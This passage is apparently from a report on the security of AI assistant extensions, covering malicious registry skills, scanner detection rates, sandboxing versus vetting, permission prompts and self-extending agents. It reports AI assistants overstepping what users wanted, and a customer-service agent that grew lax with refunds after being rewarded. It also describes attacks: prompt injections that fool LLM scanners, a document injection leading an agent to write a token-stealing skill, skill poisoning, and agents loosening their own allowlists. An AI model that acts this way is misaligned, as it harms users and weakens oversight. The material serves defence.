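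GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each refused 0.27% of the time, or one sample out of 371. Qwen3-235B did best, refusing 7.28%, or 27 samples. The researchers then told two of the models to assess each project's safety first and refuse if they found it unsafe. Qwen3-235B's refusal rate rose to 69.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 2.70% to 68.5%.

Most of the failures happened because the models hadn't been asked to check whether the projects were malicious. Even when asked, Qwen3-235B still accepted 115 of the 371 malicious samples. Refusals of malicious projects don't show how many harmless ones a stricter model would reject.

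All six models are now old, so the experiment is mainly useful as history. The closest 2026 result is in the middle row of the table above, where Ji and colleagues used a DeepSeek model to classify each skill. It caught 84.1% of real malicious skills in their original form and 56.6% after the heavier disguise. Under that disguise, it also wrongly flagged 38% of harmless skills. The increase from 69% to 84% doesn't measure progress, because finding a few harmful lines in a large project is a different task from judging a small skill. But 2026 models can clearly detect many malicious skills when prompted to check for them.

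Language models that check extensions can still be misled by an extension's own text. Cisco's scanner can use Claude Sonnet 4.6 to read skills, and in a test by Trail of Bits, that model noticed a suspicious web address but accepted the skill's innocent explanation. The researchers needed a few hours of trial and error to find wording that worked. *SKILLLITE* (September 2026) reports that smaller models have difficulty connecting evidence scattered across a skill's files. This makes a cheaper model a poor choice for a check that the user runs only a few times a year, since the savings would be small.

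Olejnik warns in *Supply-chain risk of agentic AI* that commands in a skill can run before the model has reasoned about their output, so the harm may already have happened by the time the model rejects the skill. A user who asks an assistant to check a skill should therefore provide it as plain text, in a separate conversation with no tools and no private data. At worst, a prompt injection in the text can then cause the assistant to produce a false report.

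An outside source can supply facts that the code doesn't contain. In April, VirusTotal (2026) published experimental plugins that let assistants, including OpenClaw, look up a file's reputation before deciding what to do with the file. But OpenClaw runs plugins inside its Gateway, so these plugins need at least as much checking as the skills they screen.

### Whether containment or vetting should come first

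CertiK concludes from its tests that people rely on review for protection it can't provide. Some dangerous skills will always pass, so the software that runs them should limit the damage. CertiK wants all third-party skills sandboxed by default, and wants each skill to declare the access it needs so that the assistant's software can refuse everything else. It compares this with the iPhone, where Apple reviews apps but also isolates each one. CertiK sells its own skill scanner, which makes its argument against relying on scanners more credible.

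Defenders of vetting reply that a sandbox can't detect the misuse of access it has to allow. SkillShield (2026), which sells a vetting tool, gives the example of an OpenClaw skill that Cisco caught secretly sending data out. The skill had permission to read the files it took, so a sandbox that limited only file access wouldn't have stopped it. A scan of the code found the hidden connection.

The theft is a weaker example of why to check extensions before installation than it seems, because a sandbox with no network access would also have stopped it. The falsified account number in the invoice spreadsheet is a better example, because no sandbox rule would prevent it. Reading the skill's code or running it on invented invoices might reveal the change.

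SkillShield also recommends using both measures, so the disagreement is mostly about which to rely on when the other fails. CertiK has the better argument. A sandbox with no network access stops an upload whether or not anyone has recognised the code as malicious, and an author can't get around that by rewording the skill. A scanner has to recognise the danger, and an author can keep revising a skill until it passes. Ji and colleagues similarly would keep scanners as a lightweight first filter, but not as the basis for trusting a skill.

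But putting containment first should mean only that the user sets it up first and never drops it because an extension passed a check. CertiK itself notes that people switch off sandboxes that are awkward to use or that break too many skills. Those users then depend on the checks alone, however imperfect. Checks also matter more when an extension needs more access, because the sandbox then has to allow more of what a malicious author would want to do.

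### Checking the invoice skill

For the invoice skill, the user should open the ClawHub page directly and look at the publisher's other listings. This can show whether the skill is a copy of a better-known one, though the author will still be unknown. The folder should contain only text and readable scripts. The skill doesn't need outside instructions to recognise characters and write a spreadsheet, so a link that the assistant must follow is enough reason to reject it.

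If nothing looks wrong, the user can record the hash, wait a week and check the scan results again. If the result is clean, the extension still has a 1.4% to 11.4% chance of being malicious. The user can't tell whether the author has disguised anything, so it is safer to plan with the higher figure.

The user can run the trial in the virtual machine from the earlier setup, as long as they start from a fresh copy and delete it afterwards. Giving the skill a dozen invented invoices with known totals and account numbers will show whether it copies those details correctly. The invoices should include the names of one or two real suppliers, because a skill might alter account numbers only for particular companies. If this simple trial catches half of the malicious skills and wrongly rejects 2% of the harmless ones, a skill that passes has about a 6% chance of being malicious, down from 11.4%.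 With monitoring as good as the Hong Kong tool's, that chance would be about 1.6%.

The 6% figure depends on a guess about how good a home trial is, and it covers only malicious skills. A skill written without malice may still follow an instruction hidden in a scanned invoice, and a trial won't reveal this if none of its invoices contain one. The user can test for it by adding a made-up invoice with a harmless instruction, such as to write a particular word in the spreadsheet, and rejecting the skill if the word appears.

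## Choosing between an unverified extension and a safer alternative

After the scans, the invoice skill has about a 1.4% chance of being malicious if we assume a malicious author would disguise nothing, and about 11.4% if we assume one would disguise the attack carefully. Whether to install it also depends on how much better it is than the alternatives, how much harm it could do and who would be harmed. The user may not be there to decide, because an assistant can find and install an extension in the middle of a job.

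### A procedure for the assistant

An assistant can work through six questions and stop as soon as one of them settles the matter:

1. Does the job need an extension at all?
2. Could a built-in tool, a trusted extension or a short script do it?
3. What would the unverified extension add?
4. What could it reach?
5. Could the user undo the harm?
6. Has the user left this choice to the assistant?

The assistant should answer these questions before it loads the skill's full instructions, because text in the conversation can influence its answers. The skill's name, description and registry page are enough to start with.

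Some jobs are unnecessary. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other security agencies, advises organisations to consider dropping low-value processes as well as automating them. For example, if a supplier can send its invoices as spreadsheets, the assistant doesn't need to scan them.

The assistant can try the built-in reader on three of the remaining scans. This takes a minute and shows whether the reader is good enough. It could also write a short script, although that has its own risks.

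The unverified skill is only as useful as what it adds to the safer options. The assistant shouldn't rely on the skill's description to estimate that benefit, because the author wrote it to attract users. The agencies warn that assistants are more likely to choose tools with persuasive descriptions, and ramimac notes that urgent wording in a skill can change which actions an assistant prioritizes. A trial on invented invoices is better evidence of the skill's accuracy than its description.

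The settings in force at the time determine what the skill could reach. OpenClaw has a command that shows where the assistant's commands will run, which is worth using because a user may believe the sandbox is on when it isn't.

Some harm is easy to reverse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a 0-to-10 scale for harm in coding sessions. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a company's live database scores 7, and leaking all of a company's source code scores 10. An overwritten copy of an invoice would be near the bottom, and a stolen mailbox would be much higher because the user can change the password but can't take back messages that a thief has read.

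The last question is whether the user has authorised the extension. A user who asked for a spreadsheet didn't ask for a new skill. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action in place of the user. It treats everything the assistant chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. By default, it blocks code copied from outside repositories but allows packages already listed in the project's files.

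Past approvals are easy to interpret too broadly. A user who approved one skill has not approved a different one installed later. In most of the classifier's mistakes that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

The answers lead to one of these outcomes:

| Situation | What the assistant should do | What it should tell the user |
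|---|---|---|
| A built-in tool, a trusted extension or a short script does the job well enough | Proceed with it | Which one it used, and which results look doubtful |
| The unverified extension would add something substantial, would run in a sandbox without credentials, and could do only limited harm | Ask first | What the extension adds, what it could reach and what the alternative is |
| The user has already approved this version with this access | Proceed in the sandbox | Which version it ran, and anything the sandbox blocked |
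| The extension would run outside a sandbox, needs a mail or bank login, or could do severe harm that nobody could undo | Decline, and offer the safer route | What it refused and why |
| The assistant needs an answer and nobody is available | Use the safer route, or leave that part of the job undone | What it left undone |

A safer route may also produce a worse spreadsheet, and the assistant should admit this. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith write that Anthropic wants its Claude models either to help as well as they can or to make clear where they are falling short, without presenting weaker work as their best. Anthropic also wants Claude to respect users' decisions about their own affairs, even after telling them it disagrees.

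A user who still wants a skill the assistant has declined can install it by hand. Similarly, Anthropic's classifier is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

After a refusal, the assistant shouldn't look for another way to install the same thing. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude is instructed to find a safer approach without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops and asks the user. If no user is available, it ends the process.

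### Comparing expected losses

A simple rule makes the comparison between options explicit:

net value = benefit − p × L

Here p is the chance that an option is harmful and L is the expected loss if it is. A sandbox leaves p unchanged but reduces L:

L = (1 − q) × L_in + q × L_out

L_in is the expected loss if the sandbox holds and the extension misuses only what it can reach inside. L_out is the expected loss if the sandbox fails or there isn't one. q is the chance that the sandbox fails while a harmful extension is running in it.

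L_in is rarely zero, because a useful sandbox has to allow some access.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that over a year the invoice skill saves the user $150 of work and the built-in reader saves $100. The built-in reader has a 0.05% chance of being harmful. A harmful extension costs $20,000 on average outside a sandbox or when the sandbox fails, and $500 when the sandbox holds. The sandbox fails 1% of the time, so L, the expected loss from a harmful extension, is 0.99 × $500 + 0.01 × $20,000 = $695 in the sandbox.

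| Option | Net value without a sandbox | Net value in a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in route, p = 0.05% | $90 | $100 |
| Skill, p = 1.4% | −$130 | $140 |
| Skill, p = 6% | −$1,050 | $108 |
| Skill, p = 11.4% | −$2,130 | $71 |

The two options are equally good when 150 − pL = 100 − 0.0005L, or p = 50 ÷ L + 0.0005. The skill is therefore better only if its chance of being harmful is below about 0.3% without a sandbox, or about 7.2% with one.

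At 1.4%, adding the sandbox makes the skill a better choice than the built-in reader. At 11.4%, the built-in reader is better with or without the sandbox. As before, the higher figure is safer to plan with. At that figure, the skill would have to save about $79 more than the built-in reader to be worth using, and here it saves only $50 more.

The 6% row is for a skill that has passed the simple home trial described earlier. Such a skill beats the built-in reader by about $9, which is less than the evening spent on the trial is worth.

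The table also leaves out the time it takes to set up the sandbox. The built-in reader, used without a sandbox, is worth $90 to the user. Even at 1.4%, the sandboxed skill is worth only $50 more, so two hours of setup would cancel the gain for a user who values their time at $25 an hour. The sandbox makes more sense for a user who already has one or can spread the setup time over several extensions.

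### Weak points in the calculation

The rule depends on numbers that nobody knows well. The two estimates of p after the scans are on opposite sides of the 7.2% limit, and the true chance of harm is somewhat higher than either estimate because both leave out flaws.

The sandbox's failure rate, q, is even harder to estimate, because the container-escape benchmark described earlier didn't measure escapes from patched systems. If q were 10% instead of 1%, the limit for p would fall from 7.2% to about 2.1%. Even with a perfect sandbox, the limit would rise only to about 10%, so the skill would still be the worse choice at a p of 11.4%.

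The loss inside the sandbox matters more in this example because it accounts for $495 of the $695. The $500 estimate assumes that the user compares account numbers with a separate list before paying. If the user skipped that check and L_in rose to $3,000, the limit for p would fall to about 1.6%. If better checks cut L_in to $100, the limit would rise to about 17%, and the skill would be the better choice even at 11.4%. Checking the list of suppliers' accounts helps this user more than replacing a good sandbox with a perfect one would.

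Rare, large losses account for nearly all of the expected cost, so experience is a poor guide. If 1,000 people each installed a different skill without a sandbox, and each skill had a 1.4% chance of being harmful, about 986 would do better than with the built-in reader and might well recommend their skills. The other 14 or so would lose $20,000 each on average.

Averaging also treats a 1% chance of losing $20,000 as equivalent to a certain loss of $200. That is reasonable for a large company but not for a household with $20,000 in savings. One crude correction is to count the largest losses twice. If L_out is $40,000, L in the sandbox becomes $895 and the limit falls to about 5.6%. The skill that passed the home trial, with a 6% chance of being malicious, would then no longer be worth installing.

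Some of the loss may fall on other people. A supplier whose details leak may face fraud that the user never hears about. Someone who counts only their own losses will therefore accept too much risk. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to consider the interests of people affected by its work, including those it isn't working for, so this rule should add their losses to L. But when the possible harm to others is serious, such as a leak of medical records, the user can't accept the risk on their behalf, however favorable the comparison looks.

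Small risks also add up. If each of 50 installs has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. This assumes the risks are independent, which they may not be if one campaign produced several of the extensions.

Whether a 39% chance of harm is acceptable depends on where the extensions run. With the invented losses, 50 such installs cost $10,000 on average without sandboxes and about $348 with them. If each install saved the user $50, the total benefit would be $2,500, so the sandboxed installs would be worthwhile. The $348 figure assumes that each extension has its own sandbox. If they share one, a single malicious extension can reach the files of all the others, which raises L_in.

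An assistant that judges each install separately won't notice the total risk. The user can set a yearly limit on that risk, and the assistant can record how much of the limit it has used. For example, a user who wants to keep the chance of any harmful install during the year below 5% could accept three extensions that each have a 1.4% chance of being harmful (4.1% in total), but not four (5.5%).

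### A fixed ban or judgement in each case

A ban on unverified extensions would make most of these estimates unnecessary. The assistant would use only built-in tools, extensions on an approved list and its own scripts. Government agencies similarly advise organisations to restrict assistants to approved tools and versions that somebody regularly checks. According to ramimac, Anthropic's documentation also strongly recommends using skills only from trusted sources.

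The best argument for a ban is that it is hard to manipulate. A malicious author can exaggerate a skill's benefits, disguise its code and describe the access it wants as routine. These tactics distort the estimates the assistant uses, but they would not get an extension onto an approved list.

A mistake in judgement can also affect many people at once. If thousands of users have assistants that reason the same way and one assistant accepts a malicious skill, the others probably will too.

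The cost of a ban is the benefit that users lose. In the invoice example, a ban would cost about $41 if the skill had a 1.4% chance of being harmful and the user had a sandbox. A ban costs more when no alternative exists. If the built-in reader couldn't read the scans at all, the sandboxed skill would be worth using if its chance of being harmful were below about 22%, and a ban would cost $71 even if that chance were 11.4%. Bans also favour established publishers, because new authors earn trust mainly by having people use their work.

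People may turn off a strict rule. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have used this mode or told the software to stop asking about shell commands. These figures are about interruptions, but a ban that blocks useful work would give users a similar reason to get around it.

Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer judgement to strict rules. They argue that rules can't anticipate every situation, and that failing to help is never automatically the safe choice. But they say rules work best when mistakes would have severe consequences, when judgement may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation.

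When an unverified extension runs outside a sandbox, mistakes can do serious harm, judgement is unreliable, and extension authors have a reason to manipulate that judgement. A sandbox greatly reduces the harm from mistakes, but it doesn't fix the other two problems.

Newer models resist manipulation better than older ones. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and none of the attacks succeeded. Attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with a comparable automatic reviewer, which OpenAI has since updated. The testers had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, so an attacker who optimised against the current ones might do better. The tests don't show how well the models would choose between skills.

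The most sensible policy combines the two approaches. Unverified extensions should never run outside a sandbox, and the assistant can use its judgement about those that run inside one. In the invoice example, the ban gives up little, because the skill would be worth running outside the sandbox only if its risk were below 0.3%, and even the optimistic estimate after the scans is more than four times that. Inside the sandbox, the possible losses are small enough that an occasional mistake is tolerable.

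The ban should be enforced by software rather than by an instruction to the model. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), Anthropic similarly argues for fixed limits on files, network access and execution in its own products, and against relying only on permission requests or the model's own safeguards.

Anthropic's classifier also suggests a way to protect the remaining judgement. It receives the user's messages and the assistant's proposed actions, but not the assistant's explanations or tool results, so a prompt injection in a web page can't reach it directly and the assistant can't persuade it to approve an action. A check on new extensions could similarly decide whether the user authorised an install without reading the extension's explanation of why it is needed. A separate check would still have to examine the code.

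### Asking the user

When the assistant can't decide between the two, it can ask the user. A single request takes little time to answer, but users who get many stop reading them. Anthropic's newer figure is that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, compared with the 93% mentioned earlier. Most of these requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the high rate doesn't prove that people are careless.

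Anthropic also reports an experiment that tested this more directly. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester chose. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. The testers caught only six that the classifier missed.

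The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Session length may not explain the whole drop, since people who click quickly without reading would reach 50 requests sooner.

The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than usual, though knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic also had a reason to emphasise how badly people do, because it published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Even so, the 13.6% catch rate is so low that frequent requests would not look like a strong safeguard even if the true rate were much higher.

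The experiment did not involve installing extensions, but a rough calculation shows what similar behaviour would mean. If users refused 13.6% of malicious extensions and 3% of harmless ones, an extension with a 12% chance of being malicious would still have a 10.8% chance after the user approved it.

Users examine some requests more closely than others. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections may be about the quality of the plan, but they suggest that people read it. The assistant should therefore ask about an extension once, when it proposes how to do the job, and state what access the extension would have. If it asked separately to download, install and run the extension, the user might approve each request without thinking.

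A sandbox can further reduce the number of requests. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes letting commands run freely within set limits and asking the user only when a command would exceed them. A request then usually means that something unusual has happened.

A useful request identifies the extension, its author and its version. It explains what the extension would add, what it could reach, what could go wrong and whether the user could undo it. It should also describe the alternative and recommend one of the options. For the invoices, the assistant might write:

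> I can make the spreadsheet with the built-in reader, but you would need to correct a few rows by hand. A registry skill might save you some of that work, but I can't identify its author. The skill would run in the sandbox and could read this month's invoices, including account numbers, but not your mail. If it changed an account number and you sent money to that account, you might not get the money back. I recommend the built-in reader and will use it unless you choose the skill.

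The message is short enough to read, and a user who ignores it gets the safer option. If a request has only "approve" and "cancel" buttons, the unverified skill looks like the only way to finish the job.

The assistant also shouldn't decide for itself when to request approval. The agencies leave that decision to the people who design or operate the system. Otherwise, a prompt injection could persuade the assistant that approval isn't required. The user can specify in advance what requires approval, such as any new unverified extension, additional access or payment.

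Replacing the user with a classifier isn't a complete solution either. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. That is only about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 30%. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. The company concedes that auto mode could be a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Choosing an extension that will handle account numbers deserves the same care, and users make that choice rarely enough to review it themselves.

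### What published guidance recommends

AI developers and governments have both published guidance on how cautious assistants should be. Anthropic's constitution covers Claude, and OpenAI (2025) has a similar document, the Model Spec, for its own models. The six agencies wrote their guidance for organisations. According to CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency and one of the six, they come from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and released it on 1 May.

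| Guidance | When to be cautious | Scope | Actions that are hard to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Askell and Carlsmith | Ask about real ambiguity, but avoid needless questions on simple tasks | Follow the people Claude works for, and treat instructions in documents and tool results only as information | Don't cause severe or irreversible harm, even if asked |
| OpenAI | Consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask where appropriate | Follow the order of authority among instructions, and stay within bounds | Control side effects |
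| Australian Signals Directorate and the other agencies | Stop and refer the matter to a person when uncertain | Use assistants only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, with the least access possible | Require a person's approval beforehand for high-impact actions |

All three limit harmful actions, but they differ mainly on what an assistant should do when it is uncertain. The agencies want it to stop and refer the decision to a person. Anthropic counts excessive checking as a fault, and its auto mode encourages Claude to look for a safer approach before involving the user. OpenAI is closer to Anthropic. In a separate explanation of the Model Spec, it says models doing tasks for a user should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling the effects on the outside world.

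The difference partly reflects what each group is responsible for. Developers lose customers if their assistants keep interrupting people. Security agencies get the blame when something goes wrong, but they lose little when an assistant doesn't do work it could have done. The agencies also write for governments, critical infrastructure and industry, where one bad decision can affect many more people than it would in a household.

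The two approaches to an unverified extension are compatible if the built-in reader is good enough, because the assistant can use it without stopping, as Anthropic would prefer, and avoid the risk that concerns the agencies. The approaches conflict when only the unverified skill can do the job. In that case the agencies' approach is better, because installing a stranger's code is a consequential choice that the user probably didn't have in mind when asking for a spreadsheet.

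The agencies advise organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until standards and testing methods mature. For extensions, this favours a slightly slower option that is easy to undo, such as a trial on copies of the files, over a faster one that needs permanent access.

Taken literally, the agencies' guidance might rule out the invoice job, because supplier account numbers are hard to call non-sensitive. That is too strict for most households, which already keep the same information in ordinary email. A household can still adopt the approved list. The list only needs to be a file that records the name, hash and permitted access of each extension the user has accepted, stored where the assistant can't change it.

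## Extensions the assistant writes or changes itself

If the assistant writes its own invoice script, the user doesn't have to trust a skill written by a stranger. But the script may contain mistakes, and any mistakes will remain if the assistant saves it to use again next month.

### How an assistant extends itself

Self-extension is a cycle:

1. The assistant solves a task, perhaps after several failed attempts.
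2. It saves the method that worked as a script, a written skill or both.
3. When a later request looks similar, it retrieves the saved method and follows it.
4. If the method fails or the user corrects it, the assistant revises the saved copy.

OpenClaw's Skill Workshop plugin, which was off by default in its early version, now runs this cycle by default. According to OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop*, a background review starts once a conversation has used ten model steps, and it saves any procedure worth keeping. Changes take effect without the user's approval, but the plugin keeps the previous version and rejects any change if its scanner reports a critical problem. Once a day, the plugin also tries to shorten one overlong skill. It then uses a separate model call to check whether the shorter text has dropped or weakened any rules. If the check still finds such rules after one repair, the plugin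 leaves the skill unchanged.

Shao and colleagues describe the assistant's state as θ = (M, mem, T, W), which stands for its model, memory, tools and workflow. After a task, the state becomes

θ′ = f(θ, τ, r),

where τ is the record of what the assistant did, r is the feedback and f is whatever turns experience into changes. The feedback usually measures whether the task succeeded. An unsafe method can succeed, so the cycle may keep it.

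Users of hosted models generally can't retrain them, which leaves three kinds of change.

| What changes | Invoice example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A saved script that reads the scans | A mistake in the code repeats on every run |
| Memory and instructions | A note that one supplier writes the day before the month | A wrong or planted note influences later decisions |
| The assistant's own program or settings | A new plugin, or a longer list of permitted sites | The change removes limits on everything else |

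A skill can belong to the first two rows at once.

Changes to memory can do harm even when no code changes. Shao and colleagues tested a coding assistant before and after it learned general strategies from ordinary programming tasks. Its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling the model to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised the rate only to 66.9%. In a simulated customer-service job, the assistant behaved steadily for about 50 rounds. It then gave one unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and soon began giving refunds much too freely.

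Changes to the program are harder to control. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, write such a change as

Wₜ₊₁ = Aₜ(Wₜ, φₜ, rₜ).

Here W is the assistant's structure, A is the procedure that changes it, φ is a score for the proposed change and r is the feedback. A is part of W, so if A includes a step that asks for the user's approval, a change to W could remove that step.

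### What can go wrong without a malicious author

The 12% starting estimate for a new registry skill doesn't apply to a script the assistant wrote, because no stranger published it. But a model can misunderstand the task, reproduce an insecure pattern common in public code, copy a flawed example from a web page, or build the script on a flawed package.

Telling the assistant to write safe code doesn't reliably prevent this. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) describes assistants that write protective tools, where one might expect safe code. Even when told to avoid vulnerabilities, they often wrote vulnerable tools, apparently because they focused on what each tool was meant to detect. The researchers added a separate auditing assistant that checks for ten classes of flaw and discards any tool that fails. Four security researchers who hadn't worked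 on the system inspected a sample without seeing the auditor's verdicts, and their findings closely matched the auditor's. Adding a separate auditor therefore seems to help more than giving the writing assistant further instructions.

The assistant can also write a harmful extension because it picked up somebody else's instructions while working. In one test by Lin and colleagues, a prompt injection in a document led Hermes, an open-source assistant that saves skills automatically, to write a skill that looked like a routine utility but sent a login token to an outside server.

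### The 2025 experiment on tool creation and reuse

Shao and colleagues also tested what happens when an assistant saves a tool and uses it again. They built 25 cases, each based on a different type of software vulnerability, and ran them with eight models. In each case the assistant first received a harmless task, during which it might create a tool, and then a similar task in which carelessness could do damage. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether the assistant had handled the second task safely.

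In one case, the first task was to extract an archive, a single file that holds many others, into a folder. The obvious tool writes each file to the location given by its stored name. If a name in the second archive points outside the folder, that tool could overwrite a system file. A safe tool works out where each file would end up and refuses any destination outside the folder, but the first task would not have revealed that this check was missing.

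On average, 131 of the 200 runs of the second task (65.5%) ended unsafely. The saved tool was flawed in 34.5% of runs. In another 31.0%, the tool was sound but the assistant used it unsafely, typically by leaving out a check between steps. Scanning each tool when the assistant saves it would therefore have missed almost half of the unsafe runs.

A sound tool can become unsafe when an assistant reuses it on different data. In one example, an assistant wrote a tool that removed personal details, such as names and phone numbers, from customer records. It later used the same tool on medical records, but the tool left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients.

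The experiment was small, and newer models have since replaced all eight that it tested. The rates ran from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o, a difference of only five cases out of 25. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged every model's work, including its own, so its first place may reflect bias. The figure of "over 76%" in the study's introduction, which Lin and colleagues repeat, is the rate for the worst model. The researchers designed every case around a known type of flaw, so 65.5% isn't the rate for everyday tasks. It also doesn't show how much harm reuse adds, because a model that wrote a new script for the second task might have made the same mistake.

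### Harmful lessons that outlast a session

In *Practice Makes Unsafe* (August 2026), Mao, Zhao and colleagues ran a larger test that isolates the effect of saving skills. They gave assistants 25 sequences of 21 tasks. Each sequence alternated harmful tasks with related harmless ones, then ended with three harmless tasks in a new session. Every task started in a new container with a new conversation, and only the saved skills carried over. The researchers had checked that an assistant without those skills stayed safe on every harmless task.

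In one example, a user asks for a script that sends a project's local settings to a team address and tells the assistant to save this as the standard method. Many tasks later, in a new session, the assistant is asked only for the project's usual scripts. It follows the saved skill and adds a script that sends the settings file to the same outside address, which nobody has mentioned in the new session.

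The researchers tested 21 combinations of four assistants (including Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw) with different ways of learning skills. All 21 saved unsafe skills, and 15 carried harm into the new session, so the problem isn't limited to one product. The test doesn't measure how often this happens in normal use, because half of the tasks the assistants learned from were harmful and the researchers chose patterns that tended to cause trouble. All four assistants also ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7.

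An assistant can learn something harmful even from tasks that went well. *SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who could influence which genuine successes a learning system drew on and how they were annotated, but couldn't change what had happened in those tasks or edit the resulting skill. Every experience was correct and passed inspection, but the system generalized too broadly, applying a rule that was valid in some situations to others where it was wrong.

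The study used three tests and two learning systems. "Harm" meant wrong answers on the tests, and the last column counts the particular failures the attacker intended.

| Test | Learning system | Accuracy after ordinary learning | Accuracy after the attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | AutoSkill | 94.0% | 24.0% | 73.7% |
| The same | Trace2Skill | 92.0% | 13.0% | 71.1% |
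| Whether two sentences mean the same | AutoSkill | 80.0% | 57.6% | 17.9% |
| The same | Trace2Skill | 78.6% | 3.8% | 95.7% |
| Writing code to handle data | AutoSkill | 53.6% | 44.1% | 30.6% |
| The same | Trace2Skill | 53.6% | 36.0% | 36.6% |

Of the six results, only the highest, 95.7%, appears in the study's summary. An older attack reached 93.6% in the same setting, so that setting was probably an easy target. The coding tests are closer to an assistant saving a script, and the damage there was smaller. When no attacker was involved, learning from successes didn't cause these collapses in accuracy.

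The attacker in this study also had more influence than someone who only sends the user an invoice. Even so, the results undermine the natural safety rule of saving a method only if it has worked. The assistant should save each method with the conditions under which it worked, because losing those conditions caused the harm.

### Why a sandbox helps less here

Deleting a sandbox normally removes what its code left behind, but a saved skill is supposed to remain. Mao and colleagues discarded the container after every task, but harm still carried over into the new session.

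The saved method may also run later with more access than the assistant had when writing it. The assistant can see OpenClaw's learned skills in all its work, and the allowlists that restrict other skills don't apply to them. A method learned while summarising web pages could therefore be used again in a conversation with access to mail. OpenClaw partly guards against this by withholding the Skill Workshop tool from sandboxed runs. However, it advises users who find the tool missing to use a session outside the sandbox, which gives those who want the assistant to learn a reason to give up the isolation.

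The worst case is an assistant that can edit its own limits. If it can write to the file that lists permitted sites, a prompt injection can open access to a new site by getting the assistant to add one line. A plugin the assistant writes would run outside the sandbox, like any other plugin, and can make the same change less visibly. According to ClawHub's security review of a skill that teaches assistants to write plugins, those plugins can change the Gateway's configuration.

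Limits can also loosen gradually. An assistant might add one site this week and one folder the next, each for a plausible reason. Lin and colleagues point out that comparing each version with the previous one would show nothing alarming, but comparing it with the version from ten changes ago might show that a safeguard is missing. This point is based on how such systems work, not on measurements, but comparing against older versions is easy.

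### From a new tool to a trusted one

The remedy is to separate writing a tool from putting it into service.

The sandbox settings, permissions and approval rules should be in files that the assistant can't write to. By default, OpenClaw runs commands under the Gateway's own account, so ordinary file permissions won't protect the Gateway's settings. Running the whole assistant in a virtual machine and setting the network filter from outside it is more dependable. The assistant can still suggest a change in a message, and the user can make it.

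An approval rule also has to hold when the assistant's request contradicts it. GitLab's advisory *Skill Workshop apply flow could override pending approval* (2 July 2026) describes an OpenClaw flaw that let the assistant activate a new skill through a tool call without the approval the user had required.

**The assistant should save new tools to a holding area** and load nothing from it during normal work. In an earlier OpenClaw design, a new skill stayed in a file called PROPOSAL.md, which the assistant did not run until somebody applied it. The current version has a "propose" mode in which background reviews save drafts instead of changing skills. The mode covers only these reviews, so the assistant can still change a learned skill directly when the user asks it to learn something. A user who wants to approve everything can hide the Skill Workshop tool from the assistant and add skills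 by hand.

According to ClawDocs' *Skill Workshop*, an unofficial guide, the settings that made every change wait for review in release 2026.10.4 don't carry over to the next release, so the review settings are worth checking after each update.

**Each tool needs a test, then a separate review.** *TRUSS* (2026), a study of automatically generated skills, criticises earlier systems for checking only a few features of a skill's text, since running the skill may reveal more problems. The test should run the tool in a throwaway sandbox with normal, awkward and hostile inputs, including, for the archive tool, an archive with a misleading file name. The reviewer should be a separate conversation that has the code and its stated purpose but none of the material the assistant read while writing it. Otherwise, an instruction that misled the assistant could also mislead the reviewer.

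**Promotion should apply to an exact version and record its purpose.** The record should contain the tool's hash, purpose, expected inputs and required access. It should also list the outside documents the assistant used, so that the user can find every affected tool if one of them turns out to contain an injection. The promoted copy should be read-only, and any improved version the assistant writes goes back to the holding area.

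The system should check an extension again when it handles a different kind of data or gets a new permission, even if the code is unchanged. Shao and colleagues proposed scanning each tool when the assistant saves it and having a model check it again on reuse, but they didn't test this. Mao and colleagues tested a similar pair of checks on OpenClaw. When the assistant saves a skill, one model marks unsafe passages and another may delete or narrow them but not add text. On reuse, the system prefers skills with a good record and retires those that have led to harm. Together, the checks cut the rate of harm in new sessions from 21.3% to 4.0%, while the success rate on harmless tasks during learning changed by no more than 0.4 percentage points.

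That is the best evidence for the procedure, though 4.0% is still one task in 25. If the system can't repair an unsafe skill, it adds the original to the library with a warning. For a tool that will handle private data, discarding the skill is better, as the auditor of protective tools does.

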